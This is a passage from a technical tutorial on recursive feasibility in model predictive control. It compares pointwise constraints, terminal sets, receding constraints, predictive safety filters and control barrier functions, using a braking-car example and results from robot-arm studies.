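Real actuators have limits, so engineers rarely meet the drone's difficulty in this form. Unbounded actions are more likely to appear in a simplified model that omits those limits. Compactness guarantees that the sets converge to X* as the horizon grows, but not that they reach it at a finite horizon. The system whose area shrank towards 64 satisfies the condition, yet no finite horizon gives X* exactly. Only the stopping rule confirms that a set computed at a finite horizon equals X*.

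### Guarantees that depend on the cost

If the recursion never stops, or takes too much computation, a designer may still be able to prove that one particular planner stays feasible. Boccia and colleagues do this for linear systems without adding a special constraint at the end of the horizon. Their planner steers the state to a target at the origin. They assume that some linear feedback could stabilise the system if its states and inputs were unlimited, that the permitted states and inputs form a closed, bounded and convex set with the target in its interior, and that the penalty at each step is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the target.

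Under these assumptions, Boccia and colleagues prove that for any closed and bounded set K in the interior of X*, if the horizon is long enough, the planner stays feasible forever from every state in K and brings the state to the target.

Their argument uses the cost in place of a constraint. Every step outside a small neighbourhood of the target costs at least some amount M. A plan whose total cost is at most C can therefore have at most C/M steps outside the neighbourhood, so a longer plan must enter it at some point. Near the target, a simple linear feedback keeps the system within its limits. They then show that the optimal cost falls at every real step. A system that starts in a state with optimal cost below C therefore stays in such states, all of which have a plan.

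The proof also yields a sufficient horizon. Let β be an upper limit on the ratio between the cost of the whole plan and the least possible cost of the present step. The cost is certain to fall once N is large enough that

β² × ((β − 1)/β)ᴺ < 1,

along with a second condition that is milder in the cases below. For β = 10 this requires 44 steps, and for β = 20 it requires 117. A planner may well be safe with far fewer, since the bound has to cover the worst system that fits the assumptions.

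Boccia and colleagues show that from a state on the boundary of X*, every safe trajectory stays on the boundary until it touches a limit on the state. Likewise, the car starting 5.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s has to brake fully at every step until it comes to rest against the wall. Boccia and colleagues also point to an example in which the necessary horizon grows rapidly as the starting state approaches the boundary.

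Their theorem corrects an earlier one by Primbs and Nevistić, which had included sets that touch the boundary. A system with three state variables shows what can go wrong at the boundary. From one boundary state, the controller can reach the target in two steps at a cost of at most 7. But the system cannot move at all from other boundary states arbitrarily close to that one, so their infinite-horizon cost is infinite. If the optimal cost is bounded above on all of X*, this cannot happen, and the feasible sets stop changing after finitely many steps.

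The converse does not hold. In the system x′ = 2x + u, with x and u both between −1 and 1, the input u = −x keeps any state where it is. Every C(n) therefore equals X* from the start, and safety needs no horizon. But from x = 1 the only safe input is −1, which leaves the state at 1, so the system can remain safe forever without getting closer to its target.

The theorem does not apply to the least-effort car. Coasting towards the wall at 10 m/s takes no effort, so a plan can have zero cost and still end with the car about to crash. The theorem needs a cost that penalises every state away from the target. If a designer replaces such a cost with one for energy use, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the constraint is unchanged.

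In *Recursive feasibility of continuous-time model predictive control without stabilising constraints*, Esterhuizen, Worthmann and Streif (2020) derive similar guarantees for continuous-time systems that receive a new input at regular intervals. Their results extend to nonlinear systems and include explicit formulas for the horizon. The main requirement is again that the controller can reach the target at a cost proportional to that of the present state.

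### Making the end of the plan more expensive

Instead of using a very long horizon, a designer can put more weight on the last part of the plan. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, split the plan into N ordinary steps and a tail of M further steps, and multiply the cost of the tail by a factor λ of at least 1. They minimise

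ℓ₀ + … + ℓ_{N−1} + λ(ℓ_N + … + ℓ_{N+M−1}),

where ℓₖ is the cost of predicted step k. The state and input limits apply to all N + M steps.

The method starts from a possibly very small region Ω around the target, containing the states whose optimal M-step cost is at most β. (Here β is a cost, unlike the ratio in the previous proof.) Perez and colleagues assume that within Ω, a planner with horizon M already lowers the optimal M-step cost at every step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. They then choose λ to be at least 1/α.

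Let d be the least cost of any step taken outside Ω. The planner is certain to stay feasible, and to reach the target, from every state whose optimal total cost is at most

Nd + λβ.

To see why, suppose the Nth predicted state were outside Ω. Then no earlier predicted state can be in Ω either, since staying in Ω from there would have had a lower cost. Each of the first N steps therefore has a cost of at least d, and the weighted tail has a cost of more than λβ. The total exceeds the limit, a contradiction. So the plan reaches Ω by step N, even though no constraint requires it.

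A larger λ enlarges the certified region, where this particular planner is provably safe. In the limit, the region covers every state that the controller can steer within N steps to a point where the M-step cost is strictly below β. The constraint stays the same, so neither the initially feasible region nor E changes.

Perez and colleagues illustrate this on a linear system with two state variables, N = 10 and M = 6. They raise λ from 1.3 to 10,000, and the certified region grows with each increase but stays inside the set of states from which the system can reach Ω in ten steps. A planner required to be in Ω after its first ten steps would cover that whole set, so the weighted tail does not certify a larger region than that constraint would. It does save the designer from constructing a separate controller for the neighbourhood of the target.

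The tradeoff is a weaker performance guarantee. Within the certified region, the total cost of the actual run is at most λ times the lowest possible cost over an infinite horizon. This bound is useful when λ = 1.3 but nearly uninformative when λ = 10,000, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

### Searching for a state that fails later

Simulations can reveal that a planner is unsafe, but successful runs do not prove that it will always succeed. Löfberg (2012), in *Oops! I cannot do it again*, uses optimisation to test planners for linear systems. The method searches for a state where the planner has a solution now but will have none at the next step. If the search finds one, the planner is not recursively feasible. If it proves that no such state exists, a planner that starts with a solution will have one at every later step.

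"No plan exists" is hard to express in a form that a program can search for. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The program can therefore search for the multipliers instead of checking every possible plan.

The car with n = 2 is a small example. At 1 m and 10 m/s, the next distance is 0 whatever the driver does. The brake limit keeps the speed v₁ at that point to at least 9, while the second step requires −0.1v₁ ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.1 and adding the second gives 0 ≥ 0.9, a contradiction, so the multipliers 0.1 and 1 prove that no plan exists. A search would find the state one step earlier, at 2 m and 10 m/s, from which the planner lets the car coast into this one.

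Löfberg combined the lemma with *bilevel programming*, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The outer problem is to find the troublesome state, and the inner one determines the optimal action, which the planner would apply there. If the search allows every permitted action instead, it tests for strong feasibility. Both versions are non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local solution and miss a troublesome state. To certify a planner, the solver has to prove that no such state exists, which can take very long for large systems.

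*Once upon a time step* (2023) also uses Farkas' lemma, but to design a planner instead of testing a finished one. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility from the effect of disturbances and model errors within a single time step. It then uses the lemma to turn these into conditions that a designer can impose, which require only that a feasible input exist at the next step.

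### What a long horizon costs

Each extra step adds more inputs to choose and more limits to check, and the planner has to finish before the next action is due. Perez and colleagues note that a longer horizon enlarges the region from which their controller works but takes more computing resources.

Faster control makes this worse, because the horizon has to cover the full second the car takes to stop from 10 m/s, however short the time steps are. The stopping rule requires eleven steps of 0.1 s, or 101 steps of 0.01 s. With the shorter steps, the computer has a tenth of the time to solve a problem about nine times as large. A designer can reduce the computation by using longer time steps later in the plan or by holding the input constant over several steps, but these changes alter which plans are possible, so the stopping rule no longer applies as it stands.

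The car needs much of its long horizon because the constraint checks its distance from the wall at the last predicted step but ignores its speed. A car 0.1 m from the wall at 5 m/s therefore counts as acceptable at that step.

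## Adding a safe set at the end of the horizon

A planner can avoid this mistake by checking the last predicted state more strictly than the others. The designer picks a *terminal set* S, a control invariant set of acceptable states, and requires every plan to end in it:

h(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and x_N lies in S.

For the car, S can consist of the states in which it is stopped with d ≥ 0. This set is control invariant because a stopped car can stay stopped. S can be far smaller than the maximum safe set X*, since the system only has to be able to reach it. The system may never enter S, because the controller replans at every step.

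### The shifted plan

Suppose the planner has found actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that lead through acceptable states to a state x_N in S. The controller applies u₀ and, if the model is exact, the system arrives at x₁. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} lead from x₁ to x_N, but they are one action short of a full plan. Because S is control invariant, some action u applied at x_N keeps the next state in S, so adding u at the end gives a full plan from x₁ that again ends in S. The same argument applies at every later step.

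Fink (2021) points out in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* that the shifted plan need not be optimal. The proof also works for any first plan that satisfies the constraints, optimal or not. The planning problem is therefore strongly feasible, and a solver that runs out of time can use the shifted plan.

The designer can also use the shifted plan to show that the system reaches its target. The shifted plan drops the cost of the old plan's first step and adds the cost of a new last step. The designer can add a *terminal cost*, a penalty on the last predicted state, and choose it so that, inside S, some feedback law lowers it at each step by at least that step's cost. If that law also keeps the state in S, the cost of the optimal plan falls at every real step by at least that step's cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Fink obtains the terminal cost and the feedback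 law from the Riccati equation, a standard matrix equation of optimal control.

### Longer horizons now accept more states

Let F(N) be the set of states from which the system can reach S in N steps without breaking the task constraint. A plan that reaches S in N steps can stay there for one more, so F(N) lies inside F(N + 1). Every state in F(N) can reach S and remain there forever, so F(N) also lies inside X*. The sets C(n) of the pointwise constraint shrink towards X* from outside, which gives

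S ⊆ F(1) ⊆ F(2) ⊆ … ⊆ X* ⊆ … ⊆ C(2) ⊆ C(1).

If the horizon is too short, a pointwise constraint accepts some states from which a violation is unavoidable, and a terminal set constraint rejects some states that are safe. A designer who can compute both sequences can therefore bound X* from outside and inside. If F(N) and C(N) coincide for some N, both equal X*.

If S is already X*, the chain implies that F(N) equals X* for every N, so a longer horizon can improve performance but cannot enlarge the region.

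With a smaller S, the regions may approach X* without reaching it. In the earlier system x′ = 2x + u, with x and u both between −1 and 1, X* is the whole interval. If S contains only the target at 0, then F(N) consists of the states with |x| ≤ 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. That is half the interval for N = 1, three quarters for N = 2 and more than 99.9 per cent for N = 10. F(N) excludes the endpoints for every N because the system cannot safely leave them.

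The regions can also be much smaller than X*. *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* (Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) studies a vehicle that cannot drive below a minimum speed. It can circle forever in open space but cannot stop, so a planner that requires each plan to end at a standstill would find no feasible plan at any horizon length. The designer needs a different terminal set, such as the states on a safe circle.

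### The car with a standstill at the end

The car can lose at most 1 m/s per step, so it can be at rest after N steps only if its speed is at most N m/s. For a car moving forward, F(N) therefore contains exactly the states in X* with speed at most N m/s.

| Horizon | Least distance the pointwise constraint accepts at 10 m/s | Least distance the standstill constraint accepts at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
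| 5 | 4.0 m | none |
| 8 | 5.2 m | none |
| 10 | 5.5 m | 5.5 m |

With N = 5, the standstill constraint rejects a car 100 m from the wall even though it has ample room to stop, and the pointwise constraint accepts a car at 4.5 m even though it will crash. At this speed, neither error occurs with N = 10. The ten-step standstill constraint also protects the car at 6.4 m, which the ten-step pointwise constraint allowed to coast into a state with no permitted plan. The standstill constraint rules out coasting there because it would leave only nine steps to lose 10 m/s.

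The drawback is that the car must always be able to stop within N steps, even on an open road. From 100 m at 10 m/s, the only permitted plan for N = 10 is full braking. One step later the car moves at 9 m/s, and the least-effort plan spreads the remaining braking evenly over the next ten steps. The same happens at each later step, so the speed keeps falling by a tenth per step and the car halts after about 10 m, 90 m short of the wall. With N = 50 it would halt about 50 m short.

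In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured the same tradeoff on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a ball and the ground. They ran each controller from 400 starting positions. Without a terminal set, almost 70 per cent of the runs with a 15-step horizon hit an obstacle or a joint limit. When the controller had to end each plan at a standstill, no runs did at any horizon tested. But at 45 steps, the standstill controller's cost was more than 30 per cent above the best achievable, compared with roughly 15 to 18 per cent for controllers with a larger, learned terminal set. The standstill controller's cost rose quickly as the horizon got shorter.

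### Correcting another controller's actions

A terminal set can also protect a system run by another controller, such as a learned policy or a human. A *predictive safety filter* takes the action this controller proposes and searches for a plan that ends in S and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. If a plan ending in S can start with the proposed action, the filter passes that action on unchanged. Wiltz and colleagues note that the filter is a special case of MPC with a terminal set, so the shifted-plan argument applies to it too.

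If a driver who never brakes is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a filter with N = 11 that requires a standstill at the end of the horizon lets the car coast to 6 m. Before that point, the car can coast for one more step and still stop in the next ten. At 6 m, another step of coasting would leave 5 m, which is too little to stop in. The smallest sufficient correction is to brake at 5 m/s², after which the car must brake almost fully until it stops at the wall. With N = 10, the filter would have applied full braking at the start, because stopping from 10 m/s takes all ten steps.

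*Model predictive shielding* replaces the search with a simulation of a fixed backup policy. In the procedure Lunardi and colleagues describe, before the system carries out a proposed action, the shield simulates the backup policy from the state the action would lead to. If the simulation safely reaches a known invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy for one step, which is safe because the previous check showed that the backup policy can safely reach the set from the current state.

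With full braking as the backup, the shield also lets the car coast to 6 m. It then brakes fully for five steps, releases the brake for one, and brakes fully again until the car stops at the wall. The shield can only switch between the two policies, so it cannot choose a milder correction as a filter can. Lunardi and colleagues warn that frequent switching can perform poorly, because the proposing policy does not account for safety, and that long simulations may take too long to run.

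The shield's invariant set can be tiny without restricting the system much if the backup policy can reach it from many states. With full braking as the backup, the shield allows the car every state in X*. A backup that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the shield would intervene much earlier. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* that finding a good backup policy and its set is about as complex as finding a large safe set. This difficulty doesn't arise for the car because full braking is obviously its best backup.

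### Building a barrier function from finite predictions

Filters and shields make predictions while the system runs, but Wiltz and colleagues make them beforehand. They store the result as a *control barrier function*, a function B for which the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form a safe, control invariant set.

They start from a known set F that lies inside some control invariant set V. The designer doesn't need to know V, only that it exists and that h ≤ −δ throughout it, for some margin δ > 0. For each state x, they consider the trajectories that visit F within a time T, and define

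B(x) = the smallest achievable value of the largest h between times 0 and T.

Wiltz and colleagues use the opposite sign, with safe values at or above zero, but the construction is the same.

B marks an invariant set because the best trajectory from x can be extended safely once it reaches F. From there the system can continue inside V, where h never exceeds −δ. If B(x) is at least −δ, this continuation adds no value of h worse than the worst already on the trajectory, so B doesn't rise as the system moves along it. This is the shifted-plan argument applied to a worst value. The proof requires T to be long enough to reach F from every acceptable state, and B to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. A longer T can only enlarge the region where B ≤ 0.

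For the vehicle with a minimum speed, F can be the set of positions at least 2r + δ from the obstacle, where r is the smallest turning radius. From any of these positions, the vehicle can drive a full circle and stay at least δ away. In simulations, a safety filter based on B steered the vehicle around one obstacle and around three. When Wiltz and colleagues replaced B with the distance to the obstacles, the filter could run out of permitted inputs and no longer guaranteed collision avoidance.

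Computing B means solving an optimisation problem at many sampled states. Wiltz and colleagues recommend this approach for systems with few state variables that need very fast control, and suggest considering MPC for other systems.

### When the terminal set is only approximate

Designers of nonlinear systems can rarely compute a large terminal set exactly, which is the main objection to using one. Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the highest joint speed from which their robot arm could still stop within 45 steps. Generating the training data on a 32-core machine took about 10 hours for four moving joints and about 72 hours for five, with twice as many data points for five.

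An estimate that lies entirely inside X* may still not be control invariant. In the earlier four-state graph, the set containing only B lies inside X*, but every move from B leaves that set. With such a terminal set, the planner may find no action to add to the shifted plan.

Designers often respond by softening the terminal constraint, so that the planner may miss S for a large penalty. The optimiser then returns a plan whenever the other constraints allow one, but the system may drift into a state from which it cannot recover. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) tested a soft terminal set on a simulated arm with three joints. The planner failed in 31 of 100 runs, the same number as a planner with no terminal set.

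They also proposed a *safe abort*, which requires only that the system can come to rest from every state in S. When the planner finds no solution, the controller keeps following its last valid plan, which ends in S. Meanwhile, a second processor computes a path from that end state to a standstill. If the planner finds a new solution before the system reaches S, normal operation resumes. Otherwise, the system follows the stopping path from S. S therefore doesn't need to be invariant, but the second processor must finish computing the stopping path in time.

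When the target changes, each new target may need its own terminal set. Ehmann, Köhler and Allgöwer (2025), in *Transient performance of MPC for tracking without terminal constraints*, omit the set and instead limit the plan's total cost to η. They assume that near any target, where the minimum cost of the current step is at most σ, the plan's total cost is at most γ times that minimum. If η is at least γσ, the planner then stays feasible when the horizon N exceeds both η/σ and (η/σ)(γ − 1). A larger η can admit more starting states but requires a longer horizon.

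### Moving the safe-set constraint along the horizon

A plan is safe if any of its future states, not necessarily the last, lies in S, provided S lies in X* and all earlier states are acceptable. Solvers handle such "either-or" constraints badly, so Lunardi and colleagues (2023) introduced *receding-constraint MPC*, which requires the plan to be in S at one step r and keeps track of that step.

Suppose the last state of a 35-step plan lies in S. One step later, that state is 34 steps away, and the planner requires the new plan to be in S at step 34. A soft constraint also favors plans that are in S at step 35. If the new plan meets it, the hard constraint is at step 34 again next time. If not, the hard constraint moves to step 33, and it keeps moving one step closer each time the soft constraint is not met. The planner thus has many attempts to find a later state in S, whereas with an ordinary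 terminal constraint it has to succeed at every step.

The 2023 paper claimed recursive feasibility if every state in S can return to S within N steps, even if different states need different numbers of steps. The 2026 paper corrects this claim, because the planner may change which state meets the hard constraint whenever it replans. If some states can return only after two steps and others only after three, the planner can repeatedly select a state whose return time is wrong for that step. The corrected theorem requires a single number K, at most N, such that every state in S can return in exactly K steps. The penalty on the soft constraint must also be high enough that the planner meets that constraint whenever possible.

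In the 2023 experiments, the three-joint arm had to move close to a joint limit, with a horizon of 35 steps of 5 ms. The safety margin in the table is the percentage by which the researchers reduced the network's speed estimate.

| Controller | Completed, of 100 runs | Failed, 2% margin | Failed, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Soft terminal set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
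| Soft terminal set with safe abort | 70 | 19 | 8 |
| Hard terminal set with safe abort | 70 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint with safe abort | 77 | 5 | 3 |

The remaining runs ended in a safe abort. With the larger margin, most of the reduction in failures came from the abort. The receding constraint's lead of five or six runs may be partly due to chance. The simulation also assumed that the receding controller could compute its stopping path within one 5 ms step, but the computation took up to 80 ms.

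Fontanari and colleagues replaced the single moving constraint with N planning problems solved in parallel. Each requires the state to be in S at a different step, and the controller uses the solution that puts the state in S at the latest step. Compared with the receding version at equal margins, the parallel version mainly finished more tasks and did little to prevent violations. In 500 runs per controller, it completed 4, 8.2 and 11.6 percentage points more tasks at margins of 2, 10 and 15 per cent. Its failure rate was 1.8 and 1.4 points higher at the first two margins and 0.6 points lower at the third.

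The 2026 paper tested how closely the learned sets meet the conditions in its theorems by sampling 100,000 states near each set's boundary and recording how often a solver found no suitable trajectory.

| Condition on S | Violations, four joints | Violations, five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control invariance | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Return in one fixed number of steps (receding constraint) | 0.69% | 0.56% |
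| Condition for the parallel constraint | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The parallel condition requires that, for some number r, every state that can reach S in r steps can also reach it in more steps, up to N. Lunardi and colleagues think these results explain why their controllers perform better. The explanation fits the parallel controller better than the receding one, whose condition fails almost as often as ordinary invariance. Neither set fully met any of the conditions, so none of the theorems strictly applied. Even so, the receding controller failed in fewer than 2 per cent of the four-joint simulations once the margin exceeded 30 per cent.

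By then, computing the stopping path took 1.7 ms on average, and more than 99 per cent of the computations finished within the 5 ms step. Lunardi and colleagues also ran the receding controller on a real six-joint arm that followed a box in a person's hand. The arm broke no constraint in the run they report, even when the person guided it towards obstacles. Because of friction in the joints, the planner started each new plan from its previous prediction instead of the arm's measured position. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run on real hardware, but not how well it corrects when the arm deviates from the plan.

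## Constraining only the next step

A designer who has a safe control invariant set S can also impose it on the first predicted state instead of the last:

h(x₀) ≤ 0 and x₁ lies in S.

The planner may still compare costs over many steps, but the constraint horizon is 1. A one-step check on distance alone allows the car to start 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s. A one-step check against S avoids this mistake, because every state in S has a safe future.

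### Why one step can be enough

The initially feasible region I is F(1), the set of acceptable states from which the system can reach S in one step. Every permitted action leads into S, and because S is control invariant, the planner has a permitted action there too. The endlessly feasible region E is therefore also F(1). If S is the maximum safe set X*, both regions equal X*.

A constraint on the first predicted state, x₁, also helps where the shifted-plan argument for terminal sets fails. Gondhalekar, Imura and Kashima (2009), in *Controlled invariant feasibility*, point out that a terminal set does not ensure strong feasibility in many problems, including those with move-blocking. If all inputs after the first must share one value c, the shifted plan is c, c, …, c, u, where u is the input that keeps the last state in S. The planner can use this plan only if u equals c. A constraint on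 x₁ needs no shifted plan, although any limits on later predicted states must still leave at least one plan from every state in S.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Membership in S is a yes-or-no test. A control barrier function B also measures how much room is left, since −B(x) can serve as a safety margin. In the discrete-time definition that Yang and colleagues use, B has two properties:

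- B(x) > 0 wherever h(x) > 0.
- From every state x, some action gives B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x).

The *decay rate* α is a number above 0 and at most 1. (Their definition also allows α to vary with B.) The planning constraint is then

B(x₀) ≤ 0 and B(x₁) ≤ (1 − α)B(x₀).

Inside the region B ≤ 0, the controller may use at most a fraction α of its remaining margin at each step. With α = 0.1, a margin of 10 can fall no lower than 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. With α = 1, the constraint only requires the next state to stay in the region.

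Both feasible regions, I and E, equal the set B ≤ 0. No state outside this set satisfies the constraint, and by the second property every state inside it has a permitted action, so I equals this set. From any state in I, a permitted action gives B(x₁) ≤ (1 − α)B(x₀) ≤ 0, so the next state is also in I, and E equals I. The proof uses the second property only at states with B ≤ 0.

The first property ensures that the set B ≤ 0 lies inside X*, but B can satisfy both properties even if this set covers only a small part of X*.

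### The size of the region and the freedom inside it

For the car, Yang and colleagues choose

B = −d + kv²,

because the stopping distance at constant braking grows with the square of the speed. The tunable number k determines the size of the region. At 10 m/s, k = 0.5 requires 50 m, nine times the distance the car needs to stop, while k = 0.05 requires 5 m.

The decay rate determines what the car may do inside the region. If it coasts at 10 m/s, it gets 1 m closer to the wall in one step and B rises by 1. With α = 0.1, B may rise by at most a tenth of the margin, so the car may coast only if the margin is at least 10.

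| k | Least distance in the region at 10 m/s | Least distance for coasting, α = 1 | Least distance for coasting, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 m | 51 m | 60 m |
| 0.05 | 5 m | 6 m | 15 m |

A controller can therefore be cautious even when the region is large. For example, a safety filter with k = 0.05 and α = 0.1 that brakes only as much as the constraint requires lets the car coast from 15 m to 14 m from the wall, then brakes at 1.0 m/s². The braking increases to a peak of 5.6 m/s² about 3.5 m from the wall and then eases off. In the last metre, the speed in metres per second is about equal to the distance in metres, so both shrink by about a tenth at each step and the car never reaches the wall.

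Yang and colleagues ran MPC with the barrier constraint and saw the effects of both settings. The region grew as k fell, and at k = 0.05 it filled the X* they had drawn. From one starting point, the car braked at once with k = 0.5 but kept its speed for a while with k = 0.05. At every k they tested, the states with a plan and the states that stay feasible cover the same region in the charts.

### A check at the boundary

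Those results rest on B being a valid barrier function, and for k = 0.05 it is not quite valid. At 5 m and 10 m/s, B is zero, so the state counts as safe. Full braking takes the car to 4 m and 9 m/s, where

B = −4 + 0.05 × 81 = 0.05.

Gentler braking gives an even higher value, so no action keeps the car in the region. The function uses the continuous-time stopping distance, which is too short for the tutorial's update rule.

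At speeds of 1 m/s or more, a step of full braking raises B by 0.05. With α = 0.1, the constraint therefore has a solution only if the margin is at least 0.5, which at 10 m/s means a distance of at least 5.5 m from the wall. If the car starts at 5.5 m, one step of full braking reduces the margin to 0.45, and the planner then has no permitted action, although the car can still stop. The car needs nine steps to slow to 1 m/s, and its margin falls by at least 0.05 in each, so it must start with a margin of at least 0.95, or 5.95 m from the wall, to have a permitted action throughout. Yang and colleagues say that they chose α empirically, without verifying the second property.

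One way to repair the function is to add the distance the car covers in a single time step:

B = −d + 0.05v² + 0.1v.

Full braking now lowers B by 0.05 at speeds of 1 m/s or more, and a slower car can stop within one step without raising B. The region is therefore control invariant, and the constraint can be met inside it at every decay rate. At 10 m/s the region begins at 6 m, so the repair excludes half a metre of the exact safe set.

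With the original function and α = 1, a filter that intervenes as late as possible lets the car coast from 6 m to 5 m, where it can no longer stop. With a more cautious decay rate, α = 0.1, the filter starts braking at 14 m and the car never comes near the faulty part of the boundary, so the error doesn't show up in runs that start far from the wall.

### The safety index

A barrier function's definition does not tell the designer how to find one. The *safety index*, which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in 2014, comes with a recipe: start from h and add multiples of its rates of change until the action has a direct effect. For the car this means including the speed, which braking changes at once. Yang and colleagues use the form

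φ = 0.12 − dᵖ + kv,

where the exponent p changes the shape of the boundary. The constraint requires φ(x₀) ≤ 0 and h(x₀) ≤ 0 now, and

φ(x₁) ≤ max(φ(x₀) − η, 0).

If a disturbance pushes the system out of the region, φ must fall by at least η at each step until it returns. Inside the region, the constraint only requires φ(x₁) ≤ 0 and has no decay rate. In the tutorial's runs, the car did not slow down until it reached the boundary.

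If actions are unlimited, the recipe guarantees a control invariant region. With limited braking, the designer also has to check that some available action stops φ from rising at the boundary. If the region passes this check at every step, I and E both equal that region, by the same argument as for the barrier function.

For the car, the check compares two rates. As the car approaches the wall, −dᵖ rises at a rate of p × dᵖ⁻¹ × v, while full braking lowers kv at a rate of 10k. At the boundary, dᵖ equals 0.12 + kv. Full braking therefore keeps φ from rising at the highest permitted speed v if

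p(0.12 + kv)^((p−1)/p) / k ≤ 10/v.

Yang and colleagues do not give a maximum speed. At 10 m/s, the right side of the inequality is 1. With p = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the left side is 0.90, and both regions matched X* in their experiment. With p = 2 and k = 5, the left side is 2.83, and E was smaller than I.

The second setting is too strict at some speeds and too lenient at others. At 10 m/s, it accepts a car 7.1 m from the wall. Full braking brings the car to 6.1 m at 9 m/s, but the index requires 6.7 m at that speed, so the planner has no permitted action even though the car could stop with about 1.6 m to spare. At 15 m/s, the index accepts a car at 8.7 m, although stopping takes 12 m. The planner runs out of permitted actions here too, because the car can't avoid a crash.

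Yang and colleagues also tested a barrier function on their unicycle. It required the unicycle to stay at least 0.7 m from the obstacle's centre, 0.2 m more than the task required, plus an extra distance proportional to the speed of approach. The regions I and E were again equal, and both were larger when the function required less extra distance. But they stayed smaller than the safe region of a pointwise constraint with a long horizon, and some runs that started outside them still avoided the obstacle.

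### Barrier conditions at every predicted step

Several MPC designs impose a barrier condition at every predicted step. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, wanted a robot to avoid obstacles early without needing a long horizon. A distance constraint has no effect until some predicted path could hit the obstacle. They replaced it with

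B(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ (1 − α)B(xᵢ) for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

which can restrict the robot from much further away.

They tested it on a point mass moving in a plane, with time steps of 0.2 s and limits on its acceleration. The mass had to get from (−5, −5) to the origin past a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 m. They set −B to the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. The cost in the table is the squared input summed over the run.

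| Constraint | Horizon N | α | Closest approach | Cost | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 5 | 0.1 | 1.483 | 7.620 | 28 ms |
| Barrier | 5 | 0.2 | 0.791 | 7.464 | 28 ms |
| Barrier | 5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 8.813 | 28 ms |
| Distance | 5 | – | no solution near the obstacle | – | – |
| Distance | 7 | – | 0.000 | 9.102 | 33 ms |
| Distance | 30 | – | 0.000 | 8.528 | 62 ms |

The barrier constraint worked with a horizon at which the distance constraint failed, and a smaller α kept the point mass further from the obstacle. The horizon still affected performance. With α = 0.4, a planner that looked one step ahead reacted late and did not reach the target in the time allowed, while one that looked eight steps ahead (N = 8) did. These results come from a simulation with one obstacle and one starting point. In a second simulation, with N = 12, a racing car overtook two slower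 cars whose positions it knew exactly.

Zeng and colleagues describe a tradeoff between safety and feasibility. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious, but the planner may find no solution. A larger α makes a solution more likely, but the constraint may then have no effect. They say a fixed α generally ensures only that the current problem has a solution, and they leave open whether the problems at later steps will also have one.

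This tradeoff arises because their function measures only distance and ignores speed. The same choice for the car is B = −d. The condition on the first predicted step is then

d ≥ 0.1v/α,

and braking cannot affect it, because braking changes the distance one step late. The condition on the second step applies the same test to x₁, where braking does help. The states that pass the test form a control invariant set only at speeds up to 1/α metres per second.

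| α | Least distance for the first condition at 10 m/s | Highest speed at which the set is control invariant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 m | 10 m/s |
| 0.2 | 5 m | 5 m/s |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 2 m/s |

With α = 0.1, at least two predicted steps and speeds up to 10 m/s, I and E are both the set d ≥ v. The planner always stays feasible, but it rejects a car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s that could easily stop. With α = 0.2 and two predicted steps, it accepts a car 5.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where full braking is the only permitted action. One step later the planner has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car at the wall. The repaired barrier function avoids this trade-off between rejecting cars that could stop and losing feasibility, because its region is the same for every α.

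### Checking fewer steps

*Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) reduces the number of conditions to one. Let m be the number of steps until an action first affects B, so that m = 2 for the car's distance. The constraint compares only the present state with the one m steps ahead:

B(xₘ) ≤ (1 − α)ᵐB(x₀).

In an automated-vehicle task, the planner had a solution over a larger part of the state space and needed less computing time.

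A larger initially feasible region does not guarantee that the planner will have a solution at later steps. Take the car with B = −d and α = 0.1, starting 10.6 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If it coasts for two steps, it will be 8.6 m from the wall, just over the required 0.81 × 10.6 = 8.59 m, so the constraint permits coasting. At the next step, the car is 9.6 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. Even full braking would leave it at 7.7 m two steps later, short of the required 7.78 m, so the planner has no solution. Conditions on both predicted steps would have forced the car to brake at 4 m/s² from the start.

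### Letting the planner relax the decay rate

Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, let the optimiser adjust the decay rate at each step:

B(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ ωᵢ(1 − α)B(xᵢ), with ωᵢ ≥ 0.

Departing from the intended rate incurs a penalty, for example a multiple of (ωᵢ − 1)². The planner can apply the condition to only the first M steps of its horizon to reduce computing time.

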